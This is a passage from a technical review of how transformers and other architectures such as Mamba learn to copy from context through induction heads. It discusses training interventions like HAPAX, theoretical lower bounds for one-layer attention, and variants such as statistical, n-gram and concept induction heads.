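Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed the weight of particular tokens in the loss while leaving the text unchanged. Their model had 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. To measure how each head responded to each token, they first took a trained copy of the model, made small random changes to one head's weights, and recorded how closely changes in the loss on that token tracked changes in the average loss. This gave 16 numbers per token, one for each head. The second main direction of variation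 in those numbers set apart tokens that repeat an earlier pattern, such as the later appearances of a rare biological term.

They then trained new models in which the tokens at the repetitive end of this scale counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual, with four random seeds for each weight. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form sooner and reach higher prefix-matching scores. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

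The calculation for a single head predicts this kind of response. If tokens that complete an earlier pair count w times as much as others, the head stops growing when

p(c) = wr / (wr + 1 − r).

With a reliability of 0.3, the formula gives 0 for a weight of 0, 0.3 for 1, 0.46 for 2 and 0.63 for 4. The experiment was less tidy than the formula because Wang and Murfet chose tokens by their effect on a model that already contained the circuit. The direction they used also reflects a contrast with word endings, so it does not isolate repetition perfectly. Choosing tokens by a rule based only on the text would avoid both problems.

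### Training without credit for copying

Şahin and colleagues used such a rule. They call their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves out of the loss every token that completes an earlier pair:

L = −(1/|U|) Σ ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)), with t running over U,

where U is the set of remaining positions. In "the cat sat and the cat slept", the second "cat" does not count, but "slept" does. The model still reads the second "cat" and can use it to predict what follows. HAPAX therefore separates seeing repetition from gaining anything by predicting it.

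Two models with 1 billion parameters were trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, and both were tested on random sequences that appear twice. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66 per cent below the ordinary model's.

Leaving out nearly a third of the tokens might weaken any ability, so the researchers also trained a control model that left out the same number, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the control copied with 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 for the ordinary model and 13.3 for HAPAX. Its loss on unseen text was 2.70, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 3.76 for HAPAX. HAPAX therefore copied poorly because of which tokens it left out, not how many.

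The two models differed in their heads as well as their behaviour. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them during a sudden rise early in training. In the HAPAX model only one did, and prefix matching developed gradually over about 1,800 steps. In two more pairs of runs with different random seeds, the ordinary models had 8 and 9 such heads and the HAPAX models had 1 and 2.

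The jump in in-context learning also disappeared. In the ordinary model, the gap between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens rose sharply, as in Olsson and colleagues' phase change, but under HAPAX it worsened over time. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the gap using only texts in which copying could predict neither token. On that measure, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. In this experiment, then, the phase change in the loss came mostly from the model learning to copy.

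However, HAPAX both removes the need to copy and discourages copying. Where the current token has occurred before, the position counts only if the next token differs from every token that followed it earlier. Exact copying is always wrong at these positions, so r is zero and the push is −f p(c), which is *against* copying. The model's behaviour supports this. Its accuracy at continuing repeated natural text fell during training, and six of its ten strongest prefix-matching heads lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model. A neutral test would also have to leave out the positions where copying gives the wrong answer, so that training neither favoured nor discouraged copying.

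### Learning from examples without copying

Şahin and colleagues used the same models to test whether learning a task from examples depends on the early burst of induction heads. They gave each model five worked examples and then a new question, in 34 tasks where the model should produce an answer rather than select one from the prompt. For instance, after "Greece: Athens" and similar pairs, it should complete "Egypt" with "Cairo".

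Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples, and a model can score well by repeating an answer from them. The researchers therefore ran a second version that excluded examples with the correct answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Tasks | Ordinary, usual examples | HAPAX, usual examples | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
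|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters, such as capitalisation (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge, such as capital cities (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering whole passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

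Overall, the HAPAX model did almost as well as the ordinary model with the usual examples, and better when the examples excluded the right answer. The second comparison exaggerates its advantage, because in a task with only two possible answers, all five examples then show the wrong one, and the score partly measures how well a model avoids repeating the answer in the examples. The ordinary model's accuracy at judging whether a text is positive or negative fell from 64.6 to 2.7 per cent when the right answer was excluded.

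Translation and word forms give the fairest comparison, because excluding the answer made almost no difference to either model. HAPAX did somewhat better than the ordinary model on both. It did much worse when the task was to copy. Asked to give the first of three words, it was right 19.1 per cent of the time, compared with 94.9 per cent for the ordinary model.

Both models also began to learn the non-copying tasks at about the same point in training, so a model can learn these tasks without a burst of induction heads first. Function vector heads, which carry a representation of the task, still formed under HAPAX and mattered for these tasks.

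The main comparison uses only one run of each kind of model, and the two repeats used different hardware and number formats. The random-mask control ran for only the first 5,000 of 19,900 steps. A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern (25.2 per cent for HAPAX and 23.0 for the ordinary model with the usual examples). But every model had low accuracy on many tasks, and abilities that appear only in much larger models might still depend on copying.

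A stricter version of HAPAX treated tokens with similar embeddings as the same, so it also left out near-repeats such as "National" with and without a space in front. This removed 52.5 per cent of tokens and lowered copying accuracy by 89 per cent relative to the ordinary model. Average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9 per cent with the usual examples, and to 12.8 per cent with the answer excluded. The drop may come from lost training signal, because the stricter rule also removes many tokens that have little to do with copying. Still, the evidence that copying can be removed without harm comes mainly from the milder version.

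### Copying in another part of the network

According to the formula for the push, heads should also become weaker if something else does the copying, even though the text repeats as much as ever. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, published in October 2026, come close to testing this. Their built-in copying component compares the current position with every earlier one and gives each a probability. Adding up the probabilities of all positions that hold the same token yields a distribution p_copy over the tokens in the context. The final prediction mixes this with the ordinary one:

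p(v) = (1 − λ) p_ordinary(v) + λ p_copy(v).

The model sets λ separately at each position, so it can ignore the component when nothing in the context fits. It learns when to copy through the usual next-token loss, without labels for the positions where it should.

These models formed 4 induction heads instead of the usual 13 to 15 but copied better. With full attention, they predicted the second half of a repeated random sequence almost perfectly at every length tested. On a sequence of 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model's loss was 13.8, higher than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly.

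*Copy-Paste Language Models* concludes that the component takes over the copying that ordinary models spread across many heads. The component presumably still needs the rest of the network to record which token came before each position so that it can find the right one to copy from, so it seems to replace the matching and copying steps rather than the whole circuit.

The heads may be missing for another reason. The output layer has far fewer inputs than outputs, and the training signal loses more than 99 per cent of its size when it travels back through that layer. The copying component preserves much more of it, up to 85 per cent at early positions. Blocking the component's signal from reaching the rest of the network removed most of the improvement in the model's predictions. The component therefore changes how the whole network learns as well as doing some of its copying, and either effect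 could reduce the number of induction heads. Counting the heads in models trained with the signal blocked would help to separate the two effects.

The result still matters because this experiment does not penalise copying, and so avoids the main weakness of HAPAX. Repeated pairs count fully towards the loss and copying remains useful, yet fewer attention heads specialise in it.

### The by-product objection

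Induction heads might still be spandrels, or by-products. Trott points out that previous-token heads are useful in their own right. They may also help a model assemble words from fragments. Once these heads have recorded the preceding token at each position, later heads may match on that record by accident.

Şahin and colleagues measured how much prefix matching arises in this way without training the later heads. In the ordinary model before training, they replaced the output of one early layer with that layer's output after 5,000 training steps. By then the layer contained previous-token heads, but neither it nor any earlier layer contained strong induction heads. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads with the highest scores after the swap all ranked among the top five in the finished model. The HAPAX model had started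 from the same random weights, and two of its three strongest prefix-matching heads also scored higher after the swap.

Some prefix matching is therefore a by-product, and random starting weights can influence which heads specialise. This is compatible with Fittschen and colleagues' result that identical starting weights in the attention layers did not fix the location of induction heads, because their runs began with different embeddings, which also affect a head's initial attention. However, a score of 0.122 is far below the scores above 0.8 in the finished model. The accidental tendency also concerns only where heads attend, and many of the HAPAX model's prefix-matching heads did not copy.

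HAPAX alone cannot show that training for copying accounts for the rest. It made copying harmful, so it would have suppressed copying even if copying were a by-product. The other experiments give better evidence. At a frequency of 0.01 and a reliability of 0.5, copying is right half the time, so training should not remove it. Yet the curve that Aoyama and colleagues fitted predicts a highest prefix-matching score of only about 0.04. When Wang and Murfet increased the weight of repeated patterns above normal, more heads formed, and they formed sooner. A by-product of something unrelated to copying would not be expected to respond that way.

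The experiment also weakens the idea that previous-token heads form entirely for purposes other than copying. When the weight given to repetition changed, the scores of these heads moved in the same direction as those of the induction heads. In that small model, at least part of the growth of previous-token heads seems to depend on their use in copying. This could be different in a larger model, where the same heads may serve many other circuits.

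Şahin and colleagues also tried to suppress copying by acting on the heads themselves, but these attempts failed. In a model with 160 million parameters, they reset any head to random weights once its prefix-matching score passed 0.3. After further training, the model had about three times as many induction heads as usual. The heads came back while the need to copy remained, as one would expect if they form because of their effect on the loss.

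Together, these results favour the selection reading of function. Training strengthens induction heads because copying lowers the loss on repeated text, and the number and strength of the heads change when experimenters change that benefit. The claim applies to the group of heads more than to any one of them, because starting weights and chance partly determine which heads become induction heads. The support is strongest for models of up to a few billion parameters, since no one has published a comparable training intervention on a much larger model. The contribution reading needs separate evidence from removing heads in trained models, because a component can persist after its original use has faded.

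The design reading has less support, because models learned other ways to copy. In another attempt to suppress copying, Şahin and colleagues added a loss penalty for heads that showed the usual prefix-matching pattern on natural text. The pattern weakened, but the models still learned to repeat random sequences. Their heads attended one position later than usual, to the token after the one to be copied, where a previous-token head could have stored the right answer. The built-in copying component is another solution to the same problem, and the artificial languages with independent words may have produced a third. Repetitive text makes a transformer likely to learn to copy, but explaining why it usually does so with an induction head requires a further argument about what the architecture makes easy to learn.

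## Other ways networks copy from context

The two-head design is needed partly because, in the first layer of standard attention, a position's score cannot depend on the token before it. Small changes to the architecture remove this limit, and some other architectures don't have it.

### What a single layer cannot do

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a second layer makes a large difference. In their version of the induction task, only the most recent match counts. They measure a model's size by multiplying its number of heads h, the length m of its vectors and the number of bits p that it uses for each number. For a text of n tokens, a one-layer transformer can succeed only if

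hmp ≥ cn,

where c is a constant. Two layers can manage with a fixed number of heads, vectors of fixed length and a precision that grows only as log n. A single layer must therefore be exponentially larger.

The proof treats the transformer as a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has a number between 1 and k and must find the bit at that position in Alice's list. Alice can send one message, but she doesn't know Bob's number. She has to send at least k bits, because with fewer, two different lists would produce the same message, and Bob couldn't tell which bit was right at a position where they differ.

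Now put Alice's bits into a text, each preceded by a token that Bob chooses. Bob chooses a question mark for the bit he wants and 0 for the rest, and the text ends with another question mark. If Alice has 1, 0, 1, 0 and Bob wants the third bit, the text is

0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 0 ?

A model that performs induction outputs the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

Alice and Bob can run a one-layer model on this text even though neither knows all of it. At the last position, each head averages the values from all positions, weighted by attention. Before the softmax scales the weights to add up to one, the weight of each of Alice's bits depends only on that bit, its position and the final question mark. Alice knows all of these, so she can add up her half of the sum. If her tokens have total weight Z_A and average value r_A, and the rest have Z_B and r_B, the head's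 output is

(Z_A r_A + Z_B r_B) / (Z_A + Z_B).

For each head, Alice sends r_A and the logarithm of Z_A, and Bob computes the rest. The length of her message in bits is proportional to hmp. The message needs at least k bits, so hmp must grow at least in proportion to k, which is about half the length of the text.

This method fails with two layers because the first layer can mix Bob's token into the vector of the bit that follows it, so Alice can no longer compute her half of the sum. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that no comparably short exchange of messages works for every two-layer transformer.

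The bound is less restrictive in practice than "exponentially" suggests. In a text of 1,025 tokens, Alice has 512 bits, while a layer of 12 heads that each pass on 64 numbers of 16 bits could carry 12,288. A wide enough layer could copy the whole context into separate slots of the last position's vector and leave the search to whatever comes after attention. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) notes that bounds of this kind do not show that a given number of heads fails regardless of width and precision. The theorem rules out a compact one-layer solution that works at every length. Training doesn't seem to find the larger solutions, since none of Olsson and colleagues' standard one-layer models formed induction heads.

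Two layers with one head each are enough even for stricter matching, where a head copies a token only if the k tokens before it match the latest k tokens. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves this for any k. The first head attends to the k preceding tokens with weights in the ratio 3, 9, 27 and so on, from newest to oldest, so that the mixture records their order. With k = 2, a position that follows A and then B receives 0.75A + 0.25B, while one that follows B and then A receives 0.25A + 0.75B. An MLP then builds a similar record of the latest k tokens, including the current one, and the second head compares the two kinds of record. In this example, their cosine similarity is 1 when the order matches and 0.6 when it is reversed.

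The MLP replaces the third layer, or the second head in the first layer, that earlier constructions used. According to *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024), two layers with one head each and no MLPs cannot match four or more tokens, given one assumption about the model. The number of heads and layers needed for copying therefore depends on what else the network contains.

These proofs concern what a network could compute, which may differ from what it learns. A two-layer model trained on sequences where each token depends on the previous three developed attention close to the construction. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that gradient descent finds an induction head, but its proof covers only single-token matching in a simplified model.

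### Keys that include the previous token

The altered architecture that gave Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models in-context learning changes only the keys. It replaces each key k_j with a "smeared" one,

σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1),

where α is a single number that each head learns and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is near 0, each position has the key of the token before it. In the sequence A B C D A, the query from the last A then matches position 2, and the head copies B because the values have not moved. The lower bound no longer applies, since Alice would need Bob's tokens to work out her keys.

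Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads cause the sudden improvement in in-context learning, making the heads easier to form should make the improvement come earlier. This happened in models with two or more layers. Singh and colleagues' later clamping experiments agree, since supplying the whole previous-token operation shortened the wait for the improvement. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, though they may not be the only mechanism in larger models.

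Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, applied a similar idea to full-size models. Each head learns four numbers, which mix its keys and values separately:

new key = α₁ k_j + α₂ k_(j−1)

new value = β₁ v_j + β₂ v_(j−1).

Induction requires pairing the previous token's key with the current token's value, so α₂ and β₁ should dominate. On artificial sequences drawn from 8,000 tokens, a one-layer model with this change learned induction perfectly, and much faster than a standard two-layer model with twice as many parameters. A standard one-layer model had great difficulty learning it, and a standard four-layer model learned no faster than the two-layer one.

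The change also helped with ordinary language. After training on 500 billion tokens, a model with 2.9 billion parameters averaged 38.6 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 36.5 for the standard version. With 19 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the changed model averaged 38.8 and the standard one 38.1. Xu and colleagues ran each comparison only once.

In the 2.9-billion-parameter model, 17 of the 128 sets of keys and values ended training in the induction setting, giving more weight to the previous key and the current value. Another 9 did the reverse, and the other 102 favoured the same token for both. The random starting numbers would have put about 32 sets in the induction setting, so training moved more sets out of that setting than into it. Some of the 102 may still serve induction in the ordinary way, through an earlier previous-token head, but Xu and colleagues do not analyse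 the circuits in their large models.

Other designs add a short convolution, which mixes each position's vector with those of the few positions before it. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) calls such additions Canon layers and uses a window of four tokens. It argues that global attention is wasteful for passing information between neighbours. Even mixtures with fixed random weights noticeably improved performance.

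Networks seem to form the induction circuit when their attention is modified but each key is still computed from a single position. The compressed attention that S and colleagues studied has this limit, and their model had previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5, before its induction heads.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) points out that fixing a previous-token head in the first of two layers is equivalent to shifting the second layer's keys by one position. In that sense, a model with shifted keys performs the same two operations as the standard circuit, but its architecture supplies the shift, so the network has to learn only to match and copy.

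### Copying from a fixed-size memory

A transformer keeps a key and a value for every token, so its store grows with the text. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, carry forward a memory of fixed size. Leaving out some details, one head of Mamba's second version keeps a table of numbers H and updates it at each token:

H_i = a_i H_(i−1) + b_i x_iᵀ

y_i = H_iᵀ c_i.

The number a_i sets how much of the old memory remains, b_i x_iᵀ is the new entry, and c_i reads from the result. Writing out all the steps gives

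y_i = Σ_j M_ij (c_i · b_j) x_j,

where M_ij is the fraction of entry j that survives until position i. This looks much like attention, with c_i as the query, b_j as the key and x_j as the value.

Without a softmax to sharpen the match, every stored token whose key overlaps with the query adds something to the answer. If each key consists of N numbers, at most N keys can be at right angles to one another, so storing more than N makes some overlap unavoidable.

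The size of the memory also sets an absolute limit. There are Vⁿ possible strings of n tokens from a vocabulary of V, and a memory of s bits has 2^s possible states. A model can copy every string only if each leaves the memory in a different state, which requires

s ≥ n log₂ V.

To copy 1,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the memory must hold about 15,600 bits, and doubling the number of tokens doubles the number of bits. This is the same as Alice's problem, with the memory as her message. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* uses such arguments to prove limits on both recurrent models and one-layer transformers. In 2024, Samy Jelassi and colleagues showed by proof and experiment that state-space models have difficulty copying exactly.

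Memory capacity may not explain every failure. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied selected parts of a Mamba model's internal activity by constants. This raised its success rate at finding a planted item in a long text from 84 to 92 per cent without retraining. The model's memory was no larger, so at least some of the earlier failures came from how the model used it.

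### How Mamba matches and copies

Each Mamba layer passes its input through a short convolution, usually four tokens wide, before the input reaches the layer's memory. *Towards Universality* (2024) traced how a 24-layer Mamba model predicts B after A B … A. It replaced the information on selected paths with information from a text where A or B was different, then measured how the prediction of B changed. Replacing the memory in layer 17 had the largest effect. The crucial information entered that memory one position after B, where the convolution had combined A and B. The model then retrieved it at the second A.

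A transformer stores its record of A at B itself, so *Towards Universality* calls Mamba's one-position delay "off by one". Mamba could in theory store the pair without this delay, and no one knows why it doesn't. The paper concludes that Mamba and transformers use the same induction algorithm, though its comparison is qualitative.

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) compared more architectures on a recall task. Given A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, for example, the model should answer 3. They trained small models on sequences with 32 such pairs, then corrupted the relevant key (here, the first C) and restored the original information at one position, just before the second layer. If restoring it at the value (3) repairs the answer, the first layer has already recorded the key there, as a previous-token head would. If restoring it at the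 query (the last C) repairs the answer, the first layer has already completed the retrieval.

The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for the widest models. Based alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention. The last three models in the table have no standard attention.

| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at value | Restored at query |
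|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Based shares the transformer's two-layer pattern, with a convolution in place of the previous-token head. Arora and colleagues found that, inside Mamba's layers, the convolution passed on the key's information and the memory did the retrieval, although Mamba appears at first to use a different method. Only one of the trained Mamba models used the convolution to deliver this information to the value itself, as one would expect if the off-by-one arrangement is usual.

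Mamba failed at this task without the convolution, and also with a convolution only one token wide, which cannot reach the preceding token. Its performance improved suddenly at a width of two. In a second task, where keys and values need not be adjacent, Mamba could succeed without the convolution by learning a two-layer mechanism like the transformer's. One architecture can therefore copy in two ways, depending on the parts available and the task.

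Relying on a convolution can make it hard to match a sequence with its reverse. In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave models several orderings of the same three numbers, followed by one of those orderings reversed, and tested whether they could identify the original. Transformers did this easily, but Mamba had difficulty. A convolution gives each place in its window its own weights, so 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 produce quite different mixtures. Mamba did much better once Chen and colleagues added a path around the convolution and information about position.

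Gonon and colleagues found a wider gap with a task that has no fixed tokens to memorise. Each item is a vector of random numbers, the query resembles one earlier vector, and the model must output the vector after it. Every transformer that solved the task, in tests with 2 to 32 layers, had formed previous-token heads and later induction heads. GRU (an older recurrent network), S4, H3 and Hyena all did much worse with similar numbers of parameters, even with 30 times as many training steps. Developers had designed H3 and Hyena partly for recall, so success on one recall task does not guarantee a general ability to match and copy. The main comparison did not include Mamba.

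### What hybrid models leave to attention

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) describes a broader pair of operations in large pretrained models. A gather head condenses a stretch of text, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, into the vector at its last token. An aggregate head in a later layer then retrieves the relevant summary. As in induction, an early step records nearby text and a later step uses that record to retrieve something, but this isn't induction in the strict sense because the model isn't continuing a repeated sequence.

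These operations can depend on very few heads. Bick and colleagues cut the transformer Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two. The reduced model scored 66 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Removing either head lowered the score to about 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. On a recall task with 20 pairs, the full model's accuracy fell less, from 85.6 per cent to 76 without the gather head and to 62 without the aggregate head.

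Bick and colleagues found the same two roles in two Mamba-type models, Llamba-8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B. These models had more spread-out attention-like patterns and needed more aggregate heads. The reduced Llama kept 98 per cent of its score with one such head, while Llamba needed two to keep 95 per cent and Falcon-Mamba four to keep 86 per cent.

Falcon-Mamba is better evidence than Llamba that the roles arise independently. Llamba is weak evidence because its developers trained it to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, and its gather and aggregate heads sit in the same two layers as Llama's.

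Bick and colleagues present their finding as a correction to Arora and colleagues' claim that transformers store associations while state-space models retrieve directly. They attribute the different results to Arora and colleagues' use of shallow models and artificial tasks. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because Arora and colleagues' tests inside the layers also found an association step in Mamba.

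Hybrid models, which combine many state-space layers with a few attention layers, show that retrieval from context is the step that benefits most from attention. Zamba2-7B has about six Mamba layers for every attention layer. Bick and colleagues stopped nine of its attention heads from retrieving anything at the final position but left their other functions intact. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, while scores on tests that mainly require knowledge stayed at about 70 per cent. The state-space layers were unchanged but could not make up for the lost retrieval.

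They also ran the experiment in the other direction, starting with a version of Llamba built by training each layer separately to imitate the matching layer of Llama. It scored 64 per cent on knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69, but only 33 on MMLU, where Llama scored 67. Putting back one of Llama's aggregate heads raised the MMLU score to 44, and a second raised it to 50. Replacing other layers did little or made it worse.

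*Physics of Language Models* (2026) also reports that models with linear attention or state-space layers still retrieve less well than transformers at 1.3 and 3 billion parameters. The training setup favoured the linear models, which took two to three times as many optimisation steps on the same number of tokens. The linear models also already had short convolutions, which mix neighbouring tokens, so a lack of such mixing is unlikely to explain the gap.

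### A computation or a wiring pattern

One interpretation of these results is that the motif is a two-step computation in which the network connects each token with what came before it, then uses the current token to retrieve the right connection. A standard transformer does this with two heads, one head with shifted keys can do it alone, and Mamba uses a convolution and a memory. This interpretation explains why experiments find similar steps in networks with very different parts. It also fits the idea that the need to copy from context explains the motif, since all these networks share that need.

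The two steps may do little more than restate the task, because any network that predicts B after A must connect the earlier A with B and compare that A with the current one. It would be more informative to claim that the network records the connection before it searches for the earlier A. The position-shifting design in GPT-2 would then be an exception, because it finds the earlier A before moving to its neighbour.

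The other interpretation is closer to the biological meaning of a motif. It treats the motif as a wiring pattern that belongs to standard attention, in which a previous-token head supplies the keys of an induction head. Mamba's circuit is then a different wiring that solves the same problem, unlike the yeast bi-fan, where a single wiring produces several behaviours. The failures on reversed sequences and long random strings support this distinction, because they would be unexpected if the circuits were interchangeable.

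The interpretations lead to different predictions for a new architecture, such as a deep model with both full attention and short convolutions, trained on ordinary text. If the motif is the computation, whichever components carry it out, experiments should find a record of neighbouring tokens and a later retrieval step, and blocking either should stop the copying. Good copying without such a record would count against this view.

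If the motif is defined by its wiring, its formation should depend on whether the architecture already gives each key access to the preceding token. Previous-token heads should form and feed induction heads in architectures without this access, and should be scarce, or at least unnecessary for copying, in architectures with it. Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models cannot test this properly because they have no earlier layer in which a previous-token head could help, but deeper models with shifted keys or Canon layers could. If those models still relied on previous-token heads to copy, the lack of this access in standard attention would be a poor explanation for the two-head circuit.

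For now, that explanation is the better supported one, but it depends on the architecture. If a network needs to copy and each of its keys describes only one position, it has to bring in the preceding token another way. The design reading is therefore weakest for the previous-token head, which a shifted key or a convolution can easily replace. It is stronger for the retrieval step, where networks with a fixed-size memory do worse and Zamba2, which has both fixed-size-memory and attention layers, relies on attention.

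## Heads that match or copy something else

The heads in the textbook circuit match a token with an earlier, identical one and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Researchers have also reported heads that vary either step, by matching a word with its French translation, copying a whole name at once, or lowering the probability of what they find. These are often called "induction heads" with an adjective in front. The name was loose from the start, as Olsson and colleagues admit that in the earlier work it stood for "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together".

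### Induction heads that translate and classify

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads in large models follow a more general rule. Given A\* B\* … A, the head promotes B, where A\* and B\* only resemble A and B. They supported this with three heads from their 40-layer model, all of which also show the usual induction attention pattern on repeated random tokens.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
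|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Olsson and colleagues ran the translation head on text in English, French and German. At each word, it attended to the word in the earlier language whose translation should come next, jumping backwards or forwards where the word order differed. Even when the head attended to the right word, it did not always directly make the correct translation more likely, though on balance it helped. They suspect that later layers process its output further.

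The test for the pattern-matching head used lines of two words followed by a number. The number depended on the categories of the words, so a month with an animal had one number and a colour with an animal had another. At the end of "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though "grey bird" repeats the word "bird". About 65 per cent of its attention went to lines of the right category. With four categories chosen at random, evenly spread attention would put roughly a quarter there.

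These are hand-picked examples from one model, and Olsson and colleagues treat them only as evidence that their broader claim is plausible. They offer two explanations for why the same head copies both literally and abstractly. Literal copying may be a special case of a more general algorithm, just as translating English into English is a special case of translation. Or the head may copy literally when it reads token embeddings directly, and more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers, where an English word and its French equivalent may have similar representations. The random-token test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the only matches in random text are literal repeats.

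Copying can be inexact even in very small models. Scherlis, whose two-layer replication appeared with the paper, reported that an induction head in that model also boosts tokens similar in meaning to the one it copies.

### Counting matches, and matching more than one token

In ordinary text, a token is rarely followed by the same token every time, so a good prediction should take all the earlier matches into account. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers learn to do this. It used Markov chains, random processes in which each token depends only on the one before. Every training sequence came from a new chain with its own probabilities, which the model had to estimate from the sequence.

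Suppose there are k possible tokens and the current one has already had N successors, of which c were the token j. If all chains are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the probability of j is

p(j) = (c + 1) / (N + k).

In the sequence A B A C A B C A B A, the last A has four earlier copies, three followed by B and one by C. With three possible tokens, the formula gives 4/7 for B, 2/7 for C and 1/7 for A. A head that attended only to the latest match would predict only B. A head that attended equally to all four would give 3/4 for B, 1/4 for C and 0 for A, which is risky because the loss is infinite when a token with zero probability appears.

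Two-layer attention-only models came close to the best possible predictions. By the end of training, their attention matched the standard induction circuit, so a "statistical induction head" is that circuit applied to noisy data. Earlier in training, the models predicted from overall token frequencies, and they learned faster on data where those frequencies were uninformative.

A longer match is often a better guide to the next token. In the example, the last two tokens are B A, and the only earlier B A was followed by C, not B. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, call heads that match several tokens n-gram heads. They gave models strings from an artificial language, generated by a random finite-state machine, and asked for more strings from it. Transformers did much better than recurrent and convolutional models, and a smoothed count of short token sequences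 approximated the transformers' predictions well. Akyürek and colleagues then built n-gram heads into several architectures by hand. On ordinary text, this lowered the perplexity of models with 340 million parameters by up to 6.7 per cent, so n-gram heads are useful outside artificial languages too.

Counting and longer matching need not be separate mechanisms. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that one two-layer circuit can do both. Heads in the first layer record the preceding k tokens at each position. A single head in the second layer compares that record with the latest k tokens, and gives each position a weight of

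e^(βm),

where m is the number of places in which the two agree and β sets how sharply the head discriminates. Here is what the circuit predicts after A B A C A B C A B A, with k = 2.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At β = 0 the head's output depends only on how common each token is, regardless of the match. At β = 10 it counts only exact two-token matches. Between these values it also uses partial matches, which helps when exact matches are scarce. A marker at the start of the text can supply the "+1" in Edelman and colleagues' formula, because attention to the marker adds the same small amount to every token.

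Trained transformers, including a standard one with an MLP, developed the attention patterns that D'Angelo and colleagues predicted. A hand-built circuit with only two adjustable numbers did as well as the fully trained models on sequences where contexts ending in the same token tend to have similar successors. The sequences were artificial, with five possible tokens. Still, the result suggests that, among heads that match tokens with tokens, literal, statistical and n-gram heads differ only in their settings.

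### Copying a word instead of its next fragment

A literal induction head would copy the bird name "waxwing" one fragment at a time, as "w", "ax" and "wing". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads, which they call concept induction heads, that seem to copy the whole word at once. They studied Llama-2, Llama-3, OLMo-2 and Pythia, four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

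Their test looks for a head that promotes a token too early. They wrote some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again followed by "w". A second prompt had the same ending but an unrelated first half, so nothing in it pointed to "waxwing". They took a head's output from the first prompt, at the last random token before the final "w", and inserted it at the same place in the second. The head's score is the average change in the probability of the word's second token, c₂:

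concept copying score = average of [P(c₂ with the output inserted) − P(c₂ without it)].

At that position the next token is "w", not "ax", so a head that raises "ax" from there is probably carrying the whole word. To find ordinary induction heads, which they call token induction heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the change in the next token. They also checked whether any head carries the token after next in a purely random sequence. The largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real names, which suggests that the concept heads copy meaningful units and not just runs of tokens.

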